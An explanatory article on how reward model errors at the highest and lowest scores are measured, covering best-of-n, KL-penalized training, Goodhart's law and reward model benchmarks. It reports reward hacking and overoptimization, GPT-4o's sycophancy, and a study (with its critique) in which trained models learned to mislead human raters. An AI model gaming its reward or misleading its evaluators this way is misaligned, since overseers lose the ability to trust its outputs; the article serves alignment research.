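# Measuring reward model error at the highest and lowest scores when trustworthy labels run out

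## What does it mean for a reward model to be wrong at the extremes?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers of language models use reward models because people cannot judge everything a language model writes. People judge a modest number of responses, a neural network learns to predict their judgments, and the network scores everything else. Its score is a proxy for true quality, which is how good a response is by the standard that matters, whether or not anyone can observe it.

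A reward model that is roughly right across ordinary responses may still be badly wrong on the few it scores highest or lowest, and those few matter disproportionately. Training and selection methods favor the highest-scoring responses, so errors there affect the language model's behavior. Errors at the low end matter for safety, because a developer who wants to block dangerous output needs the worst responses to get low scores. Yet test sets contain few responses at either extreme, and judges are least sure how to rate them. "Error" can also mean several different things here, and two sensible ways of looking for it give contradictory results.

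### Learning a score from comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical procedure. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking was split into every possible pair, which gave six comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. To build the reward model, the researchers removed the final layer of a GPT-3 model and trained the rest to output one number.

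Turning choices into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the version that applies to language models. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))].

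Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. For this gap of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 2 would give 88%, a gap of 3 about 95%, and equal scores 50%. Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so less probable choices lead to larger adjustments.

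In tournaments, the original kind of application for the Bradley–Terry model, a statistician estimates each competitor's strength from that competitor's matches. A reward model is one network that has to score every possible response to every possible prompt, including responses that nobody ever compared with anything, so it scores unusual responses by generalizing from more usual ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that, because of this difference, the classical theory does not carry over directly to reward models.

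### Scores without a natural zero

Adding 100 to the scores of both A and B leaves the predicted probability at 73%, so comparisons only provide information about differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues state formally that two reward functions imply exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could therefore add 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 5 from the score of every response to another, and no comparison between responses to the same prompt would reveal it.

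Researchers choose by convention which reward model score counts as zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that demonstrations written by people averaged zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead sets the starting language model's average score to zero. Neither convention gives a score an absolute meaning, so *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls preference scores "not directly meaningful" and works with the differences between them.

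Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change which response is best, so it does not affect optimization. It does make error harder to measure. Saying that the reward model overstates quality by 1.5 is meaningless until someone puts the proxy and true quality on a common scale with a common zero. Comparisons across prompts are even less reliable. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned utilities are meaningfully comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If people compared poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, we can't tell from the scores how a poem at +3 compares with a proof at +3. An evaluator who pools many prompts and takes the top 1% of raw scores may mostly have selected prompts with a large arbitrary constant.

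### How developers use the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. Because it uses only the ranking, best-of-n returns a response even when all n are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this choosing the least bad option, and found that the number of unacceptable responses it let through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. Their remedy is to let labelers reject every response on offer and to define the score as the log odds that a labeler would choose the response over rejecting them all. A positive score then means that the response is acceptable for this prompt, which ordinary comparisons cannot establish.

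Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. Rafailov and colleagues explain that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Using the penalty for this purpose means assuming that the scores become inaccurate somewhere beyond the training data.

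Either method, pushed too far, can lead to overoptimization, the point past which raising the proxy score lowers true quality. Gao and colleagues traced this rise and fall in quality in experiments that used a larger reward model in place of human judges. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what people wanted. Lambert's examples include long, confident, unhelpful answers and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Lambert also describes an extreme case of sycophancy, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, after an April 2025 update, validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Preference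 data can reinforce sycophancy by overweighting support relative to accuracy.

### Misordering, misstatement and uneven error

A reward model misorders two responses when it gives the worse one the higher score. It misstates quality at a given score when responses with that score are, on average, better or worse than the score implies. Its error is uneven when its mistakes vary more widely in some score ranges than in others, even if they average zero in every range.

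A model can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a small amount of misordering puts no useful limit on squared error (the average squared distance between score and quality), and vice versa. For example, a proxy that multiplies true quality by ten never misorders responses, but it greatly overstates the quality of the best ones. If a proxy's errors are never larger than a hundredth of a point, its squared error is tiny, but it can still order responses nearly at random when their quality differs by only a thousandth of a point.

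The distinction affects how to interpret a finding by Bai and colleagues. Their reward model predicted human choices less accurately as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to exceed. This may be partly because the model is worse at the top, since telling apart sophisticated responses takes more capability and the training data held few very good responses. But Bai and colleagues also point out that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. When the gap is 0.2, even a perfectly calibrated Bradley–Terry model would be right only 55% of the time on average. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from smaller score gaps rather than reward model error, and the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how much.

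Uneven error is the easiest of the three to overlook and can do the most damage among the highest scores. Suppose half of all responses have true quality +1 and half have −1. The errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 1 among the good responses and 3 among the bad. Among responses scoring above +1, good ones outnumber bad ones two to one. To score above +5, a good response needs an error of more than four standard deviations, while a bad one needs more than two, so bad responses outnumber good ones in that range by about 700 to one. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for normally distributed errors. As n grows, best-of-n converges on responses of the quality level with the widest errors, and if that level is below average, selecting by score does worse than picking at random.

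### Two readings of "error at a score of +3"

The phrase "error at the top" is also ambiguous about which score defines the top. An evaluator can take the responses with high proxy scores and ask how good they truly are, or take the responses of high true quality and ask how the proxy scored them. The two approaches give different answers, even for an ordinary reward model.

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. For every response with a proxy score of +3, quality and error add up to 3. Because they have identical distributions, each averages 1.5 across these responses. The proxy therefore overstates their quality by 1.5 on average.

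Because the error is independent of true quality, it averages zero in any group of responses selected by true quality. Responses whose true quality is +3 therefore have a mean proxy score of exactly 3, so the proxy does not overstate their quality on average.

Both calculations are correct but describe different sets of responses. About 1.7% of all responses have a proxy score above +3, while only 0.13% have true quality above +3. Most responses with proxy scores near the top are good but not exceptional, and positive error raised their scores. Of those scoring exactly +3, about one in 60 is as good as its score, and the same share is worse than average. Likewise, responses with a proxy score of −3 have a mean quality of −1.5, so the proxy makes them look worse than they are on average, while for responses of true quality −3 the proxy is right on average.

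In this example, the reward model overstates quality at the top but is no less reliable there. At every score, true quality has a variance of one half (a standard deviation of about 0.71) around its mean for that score. The overstatement grows with the score, from 0.5 at +1 to 2.5 at +5, because more extreme scores tend to contain larger chance errors.

One might try to repair the proxy by halving every score. The table shows what happens to the same responses.

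| Responses examined | Mean true quality | Mean original score | Original error | Mean halved score | Halved error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score +3 (halved: +1.5) | 1.5 | 3 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| True quality +3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

Halving the score removes the overstatement at a given score but creates an understatement at a given quality. No adjustment can remove both errors unless the proxy is perfect. Let S be the proxy score and R the true quality. If S equaled R on average at every level of R, the mean of SR would equal the mean of R². If R also equaled S on average at every level of S, the mean of SR would equal the mean of S². All three means would then be equal, so the mean of (S − R)² = S² − 2SR + R² would be zero and the proxy would have no error.

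The halved proxy has a problem that weather and economic forecasters call the forecaster's dilemma. The public tends to judge forecasts after a disaster, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that evaluating only such cases can discredit even the most skillful forecast. Well-calibrated forecasts then look as if they failed to anticipate extreme events, which gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) advises evaluators to group cases by forecast and average the outcomes, which for a reward model means grouping by proxy score. If an auditor collects a hundred known disasters and finds their scores too mild, that does not show that low scores are miscalibrated.

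Slicing by true quality is still useful for someone running a filter, who wants to know how many of the truly dangerous responses will get past it. Someone picking the highest-scoring response needs to slice by proxy score instead, because only that shows how good high-scoring responses actually are.

### From regression to Goodhart's law

The worked example is a special case of a formula in Gao and colleagues. For normally distributed quality and independent, normally distributed error,

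mean quality at score s = mean quality + (s − mean quality − mean error) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

When quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score of +3 corresponds to a mean quality of 1.5. If the error variance is 0.25 instead of 1, the mean quality at that score is 2.4, and if it is 3, the mean quality is 0.75. The formula also holds approximately for small, bounded errors with other distributions.

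Under this formula, expected quality always rises with the score, even when the score overstates it. In the worked example, the winner of best-of-100 has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true quality of about 1.8. That is far better than a random draw, though a perfect judge would have found a response at 2.5. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall at high proxy scores in their experiments, and conclude that either the formula's assumptions fail or another mechanism is at work.

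Whether an extremely high score reflects high quality or a large error can depend on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues analyze this for independent errors when true quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, each additional point of error is increasingly unlikely, so expected quality approaches its maximum as the score rises. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor per point, higher scores eventually give no more information about quality, and expected quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, very large errors are rare but still likely enough that a sufficiently high score is almost certainly a mistake, and expected quality falls back to the average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise finds that the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal determines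 whether optimizing the proxy too far is merely useless or actually harmful.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues apply each to reward models. Regressional Goodhart, the mechanism in the worked example, occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error. Extremal Goodhart occurs when high scores lie outside the range the proxy was trained on, as when longer answers were better throughout the training data and the score keeps rising with length after extra length stops helping. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, so increasing the feature doesn't improve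 quality. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent with different goals manipulates the proxy, and that agent may be the language model being trained.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality they saw mainly to the extremal mechanism. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. An evaluator who knows the variances can correct for regression using ordinary responses, but to detect a relationship that changes only at the extremes, the evaluator needs to know the true quality of responses there.

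### Where the value for true quality comes from

In the worked example true quality was known by stipulation. With real responses an evaluator has only a label, some person's or instrument's judgment of quality, and can compute only the difference between proxy and label:

proxy − label = (proxy − true quality) − (label − true quality).

The label's own error enters the measured error with the opposite sign, and how much harm it does depends on how the responses are sliced. If the labels contain random noise unrelated to the proxy's error, slicing by proxy score still works, because the labels of responses scoring +3 still average 1.5, given enough of them. Slicing by true quality fails because the evaluator has to use the noisy labels to form the group. Suppose the labels have an independent error of variance 1 on top of true quality. Responses labeled +3 then have a mean true quality of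 1.5 and a mean proxy score of 1.5, so the proxy appears to understate their quality by 1.5 even though the two means are equal.

An error that the labels and the proxy share is worse because it cancels out of the difference between them. If the labels contain all of the proxy's errors, responses scoring +3 will get labels averaging 3, and a real overstatement of 1.5 will measure as zero. Bai and colleagues report that their preference models strongly favored a fluent account of US presidential elections, full of subtle inaccuracies, over a plain admission of not knowing. A hurried labeler could easily choose the same way. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball, and they note that their own experiments leave out this gap between what labelers approve and what they want.

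Good labels are scarce even for ordinary responses. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues describe fresh human feedback as slow and expensive to collect. Extreme responses are also rare. In the worked example, a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 17 with a proxy score above +3 and one or two with a true quality above +3. An evaluator can search for more high-scoring responses, but this also selects for responses that the reward model overrates. The evaluator would then be checking the reward model with judgments much like those it was trained on.

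## Why does average accuracy say so little about the extremes?

Developers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor high scores so strongly that most of the range hardly affects the result. Errors among the highest scores can therefore ruin the responses a developer uses while barely lowering the reward model's accuracy.

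### The part of the range that best-of-n uses

We can rank all the responses a language model might give to a prompt by proxy score. A response's position in the ranking, u, runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, so a response at u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the others. The calibration curve Q(u) is the mean true quality of responses at position u. Using positions avoids the problem that the proxy score's zero point is arbitrary.

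A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so it lands below u with probability u. The winner of best-of-n lands below u only if all n responses do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's probability density at position u, which is n uⁿ⁻¹. Weighting the mean quality at each position by this density gives

expected true quality of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

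Gui and colleagues describe this identity as standard and credit the approach to a 2025 paper by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues. The identity requires independent draws and scores without ties, but no assumption about how the reward model's errors behave. The table shows how much of the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ falls in different parts of the range.

| n | Lower half | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
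| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 6% | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 81% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
| 256 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 92% | 23% |
| 1,024 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 64% |

At n = 64, the weight above the 99th percentile is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%, which Gui and colleagues round to half. The lower half of the range has almost no influence.

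For a given prompt, accuracy on random pairs of right and wrong answers determines exactly how well best-of-2 works (the row for n = 2). Suppose a share p of the responses are right and the rest are wrong. Best-of-2 returns a right answer if both draws are right, or if one is right and the reward model scores it higher. Its success rate is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p) × accuracy. But only 2% of the weight in best-of-2 lies in the top 1% of scores, so accuracy gives very little information about best-of-64.

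### Faults too high up to show

Suppose two reward models have the same calibration curve except in the top 1% of scores. Best-of-n gives different results for them only when the winner comes from that top 1%, which is unlikely for small n. Gui and colleagues show that if two curves differ only in the top fraction δ, the expected qualities differ by at most the full range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is never more than nδ. A fault in the top fraction δ therefore has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so best-of-n depends mainly on the top 1/n of the curve.

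Considering what one more draw adds leads to the same conclusion. An extra response changes the outcome only if it beats the best one so far. After n draws, the expected benefit of another depends mostly on how quickly quality rises near the n/(n + 1) quantile, which is about the 98.5th percentile for the 65th draw.

A reward model can have a fault that barely lowers its average accuracy but makes best-of-n worse than picking at random when n is large. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a response at score quantile u has quality Q(u) = u, except that responses in the top 0.1% of scores have quality 0. The expected quality of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.999ⁿ⁺¹. It rises from 0.50 at n = 1, which is a random pick, to a peak of 0.94 at n = 31, then falls to 0.92 at n = 64, 0.77 at n = 256 and 0.36 at n = 1,024. Only 0.2% of random pairs contain a response from the top 0.1%, so the fault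 can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Gui and colleagues also prove that more draws can make best-of-n worse on average only if the calibration curve falls somewhere. An evaluator cannot rule out such a fall from a finite set of responses. Suppose a test with up to 256 responses per prompt shows quality still rising. A fault in the top-scoring 1 in 25,600 responses would change those results by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it could still bring quality back down to average once n was large enough. Gui and colleagues therefore advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of responses they tested.

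### The exponential weight in reinforcement learning

In the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the trained model gives each response its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further toward high scores.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this solution to work out where errors do the most harm. They treat the proxy score as a function f of true quality. They assume that the true quality of the starting model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the proxy scores are too. Their theorem then gives

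expected true quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with score u, so it plays the role of Q(u) in the best-of-n identity. The denominator only makes the weights add up to 1. At β = 0.2, the weight at the top of the range is e⁵ (about 148) times the weight at the bottom. The theorem also shows that the KL divergence is the same for every such f, so good and bad proxies move the language model equally far from its starting point and differ only in the true quality of the resulting responses.

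On this scale β = 0.2 is mild, even though the ratio of 148 sounds extreme. Its KL divergence is 0.65, about the same as best-of-4, and it puts only 5% of the weight on the top 1% of scores. At β = 0.01 the KL divergence matches that of best-of-99, and the top 1% gets 63% of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues compare proxies that reverse the order of the best responses with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. When the reversal is at the top, performance looks acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapses as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly approaches the best possible result at moderate divergence. According to the formula, at β = 0.2, reversing the top tenth lowers quality 90 times as much as reversing the bottom tenth.

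But both losses are small. Reversing the top tenth at β = 0.2 lowers expected quality by only 0.003. Even under the strongest optimization, quality would fall no lower than 0.9, because the highest scores would still go to responses from the best tenth. A developer has more reason to fear a mediocre response with a top score, and the theorem's assumptions limit what we can conclude from it about that case.

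The theorem's main limitation is that its proxy is a deterministic function of true quality. Two equally good responses always get the same score, so the theorem leaves out the chance errors behind regression to the mean, as well as errors that depend on length or style. Together with the assumption about how scores are spread, this also nearly guarantees a reassuring result. If the best 10% of responses get the right scores, they fill the top 10% of the score range, and no worse response can score that high. A real reward model could rank excellent responses perfectly among themselves and still score some polished but bad responses above all of them.

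Assuming that true quality is uniform is less restrictive, since an evaluator can always express quality as a percentile. But percentiles hide how bad a response is, so a dull response and a dangerous one can both count as 0. Assuming uniform proxy scores matters more, because the exponential weight depends on the size of the scores, not only their order. Suppose the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.2, the ideal solution raises the average score by five standard deviations. Half of the trained model's responses would then have scores that only one in 3.5 million of the starting model's responses exceeds. Developers usually stop training well short of the ideal solution, but the calculation shows how quickly reinforcement learning can move a model away from the responses used to test the reward model.

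### Few pairs at the top, and close ones

If an evaluator draws pairs of responses at random, one pair in 100 will have both responses in the top 10% of scores, and one in 10,000 will have both in the top 1%, so even a large test set contains very few comparisons between two of the highest-scoring responses.

In an early test of accuracy at the top, Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that accuracy fell as they raised the minimum score for both responses in a pair. To compare reward models of several sizes, they shifted the scores so that every model had the same average score on a held-out test set. From the fall in accuracy they inferred that reinforcement learning would bring diminishing returns once a language model's responses scored high enough, and that developers should keep collecting comparisons from improved models. Their later data included 22,000 comparisons from models trained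 with reinforcement learning, and they updated those models about once a week for five weeks.

That fall in accuracy combines three causes. Harder comparisons and scarce training data would mean that the reward model is worse at the top, but the closeness of high-scoring pairs would not.

An evaluator can remove the effect of closeness by comparing pairs with the same quality gap. In the invented numbers below, "close" pairs have a small quality gap and "clear" pairs have a large one.

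| Score range | Accuracy on close pairs | Accuracy on clear pairs | Share of pairs that are close | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 58% | 76% | 30% | 70.6% |
| High | 58% | 76% | 80% | 61.6% |

Overall accuracy drops by nine points, even though the reward model is as good at the top as in the middle. It would be worse at the top if its accuracy on clear pairs there were 68% instead of 76%.

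With the gaps matched, an evaluator could distinguish the two remaining causes by changing the training. If adding comparisons between excellent responses restored the accuracy, the likely cause would be a lack of data. If it did not, but a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons did better, the cause would more likely be the original model's limited capability.

It is hard to measure how large each quality gap is. Proxy scores are not reliable for this, because among the highest scores, a difference in proxy score may come entirely from error. Another option is to ask many people to compare each pair of responses and use the share who prefer one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% majority corresponds to a quality gap of 1. This method requires many judgments per pair from people who are able to judge such responses.

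Another check needs no new labels. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the score gap in one figure and against the score threshold in another. An evaluator could combine the two by plotting accuracy against the score gap for high-scoring pairs only. If the reward model is calibrated at the top, the points should follow the same Bradley–Terry curve as everywhere else. If they fall below it, score differences at the top overstate how strongly people prefer the higher-scoring response, though the plot would not show why.

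### What benchmarks measure

Current benchmarks mostly avoid close pairs by comparing clearly right responses with clearly wrong ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model in the main results averaged 84%, with 98% at spotting off-topic answers, 97% on safety and 66% on following precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. The Ties area instead uses questions with several equally good answers and checks whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

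*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) breaks its results down by subject and style. GPT-4o wrote the correct responses and, for most subjects, the subtly wrong ones. Each response has a short, a detailed and a formatted version. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement." A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. When the wrong response had the more appealing style, leading reward models chose correctly 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. This matters at the top of the range because best-of-n would pick the longer wrong sentence from the three in the example.

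PPE, the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), comes closest to measuring error at the highest scores. It has 16,038 human preferences between pairs of responses and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 responses marked right or wrong. Evaluators can plot how often the highest-scoring of n responses is right as n grows from 1 to 32. On a set of coding problems, many reward models' top-scoring responses became less likely to be right as n grew past a certain point. But 32 responses provide little information about scores above roughly the 97th percentile. Frick and colleagues also dropped most prompts for which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right. They had good reasons, such as removing lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but a wrong answer has the most chances to get the top score when few responses are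 right.

These three benchmarks report their headline results by subject, style or type of prompt, not by how high the responses score. Frick and colleagues also report quantiles, but these are quantiles of a reward model's performance across types of prompt. They found that a reward model's performance on its weaker categories predicted the quality of the language model trained with it better than its average performance did. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for personal preferences, checks its rankings with measures that put more weight on ordering the best reward models correctly, but these measures don't test how a reward model orders the best responses.

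### Why average accuracy still predicts performance

There is good evidence that average accuracy is useful. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance. Frick and colleagues trained a language model with each of nine reward models and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models through Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous responses. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than any other measure they tried. In Gui and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where limiting n would help almost as well as a measurement of the top scores did.

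These findings are compatible with the identity for best-of-n. A reward model that is better on ordinary responses is often better on high-scoring ones too, so accuracy can help a developer choose between reward models, but it doesn't show how strongly to optimize against the chosen one. The tests also used fairly weak selection. Frick and colleagues trained on preferred responses that were each the highest-scoring of 16. A response selected this way has a 15% chance of being in the top 1% of scores and less than a 2% chance of being in the top 0.1%.

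Accuracy predicts the trained language model's performance less well under reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained language models against 17 reward models using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different base models, even if the reward model scored high on the benchmark. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the trained model's performance, and warns that accuracy may not fully reflect overoptimization.

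### Benchmark designs that track overoptimization

A benchmark might do better if its designers chose the test responses with overoptimization in mind. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 benchmark designs on mathematics problems. For each of 14 reward models, they drew 1,024 responses per problem and plotted the proxy score and the true success rate as selection became stronger. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two fitted curves divided by the area under the true one, and checked how closely each design's scores tracked this measure across the reward models. The table gives the r² for six designs with one of their two language models. A value of 1 would mean the benchmark predicted overoptimization perfectly.

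| Right responses | Wrong responses | What counts as success | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 written by a person | 1 from an early version of GPT-4 | Right beats wrong | 0.03 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | Right beats wrong | 0.82 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from randomly chosen models | Right beats all three | 0.92 |
| 3 styles of one response | 3 styles of one response | Average over nine pairs | 0.41 |
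| 3 from randomly chosen models | 3 from randomly chosen models | Average over nine pairs | 0.89 |
| 3 from randomly chosen models | 3 from randomly chosen models | Every right one beats every wrong one | 0.94 |

The design in the first row, which the original RewardBench used for mathematics, had almost no relationship with overoptimization. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the machine-written solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart by length alone. Having GPT-4o rewrite the human solutions removed much of this difference. Taking wrong answers from several models also helped, probably because it tested the reward model on more kinds of mistake. Restyling a single answer added much less variety. Slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommend that, on a fixed budget, evaluators add more responses per prompt before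 adding more prompts.

The success rule in the last row also matches how best-of-n works. Under that rule, a reward model fails if any wrong answer outscores a right one, so the result depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer. Best-of-n similarly fails when one wrong answer outscores everything else. Averaging over pairs makes that failure count for less, because the right answers may still win the other comparisons.

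Kim and colleagues caution against simply choosing the design with the highest r². One design had an r² close to 0.9 with overoptimization but only 0.74 with performance after PPO, while another design reached more than 0.83 with performance after PPO. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks. The difference may also be partly chance, since 14 reward models are too few to separate such similar figures with confidence. Their measure of overoptimization is also limited because it captures the gap between the proxy and true curves, which can be large even if true quality never falls.

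The evidence outside mathematics is weaker. In a test of nine reward models using best-of-16 sampling, the approach predicted coding performance better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, its r² was not statistically significant, though it ranked the reward models in roughly the right order. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with safety performance in the same test.

A benchmark with a handful of responses per prompt can therefore help predict which reward models will stay reliable under strong selection, but it does not measure how wrong any of them is in the top 0.1%. Measuring that directly requires many more responses. Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 scores for each reward model, and they could mark the selected answers automatically because the problems had known solutions. For essays or advice, someone would have to judge whether the highest-scoring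 responses are as good as their scores suggest.

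## Can people judge the best responses?

Asking people whether a high-scoring response is good becomes less useful as responses improve, for three reasons. Raters may miss a flaw. The responses may be equally good, so neither choice is right. Raters may also notice the same things in both responses but value them differently.

If raters miss the flaws that fool the reward model, their labels make the model look better than it is. Forcing raters to choose between equally good responses makes the model look worse than it is. If raters want different things, true quality has no single value until the evaluator decides whose judgment counts.

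Low agreement between raters doesn't show which problem is present, and high agreement may only mean that everyone missed the same flaw. An evaluator can learn more by asking the same rater to judge the same responses twice, some weeks apart, and by pointing out any flaws found later. The table shows what to expect if only one problem is present.

| Problem | Same rater, asked twice | Different raters | After someone points out a flaw |
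|---|---|---|---|
| Missed flaw | Same choice | Mostly agree | Raters change their minds |
| Equally good responses | Choice varies | Split about evenly | No decisive flaw to point out |
| Different values | Same choice | Split along consistent lines | Raters mostly keep their choices |

### Flaws that raters miss

In the best-known experiment on missed flaws, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a language model against a reward makes its mistakes harder to spot (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They used tasks with known answers, so they could check the raters' judgments as well as the model's responses.

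In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several readers with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the other task, the model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average). The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, which they could consult, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

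For the passages, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong responses that raters accepted, before and after |
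|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of their responses, but the models' correctness barely improved. In the first row, raters became less accurate than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, since raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. One of those programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clearer and raters easily found the mistake.

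In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious faults in the original paper's training setup. The code cut the passages so short that the language model usually could not have worked out the answer, and the reward models never saw the passages. The language model therefore had no way to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model with a newer language model, full passages and several smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup, it had stayed near 50%.

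In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues replied that many companies also truncate text and that real raters don't have time to check long articles. But a developer would normally try to avoid both conditions, so the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The programming result may be more reliable. The setup also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of that effect.

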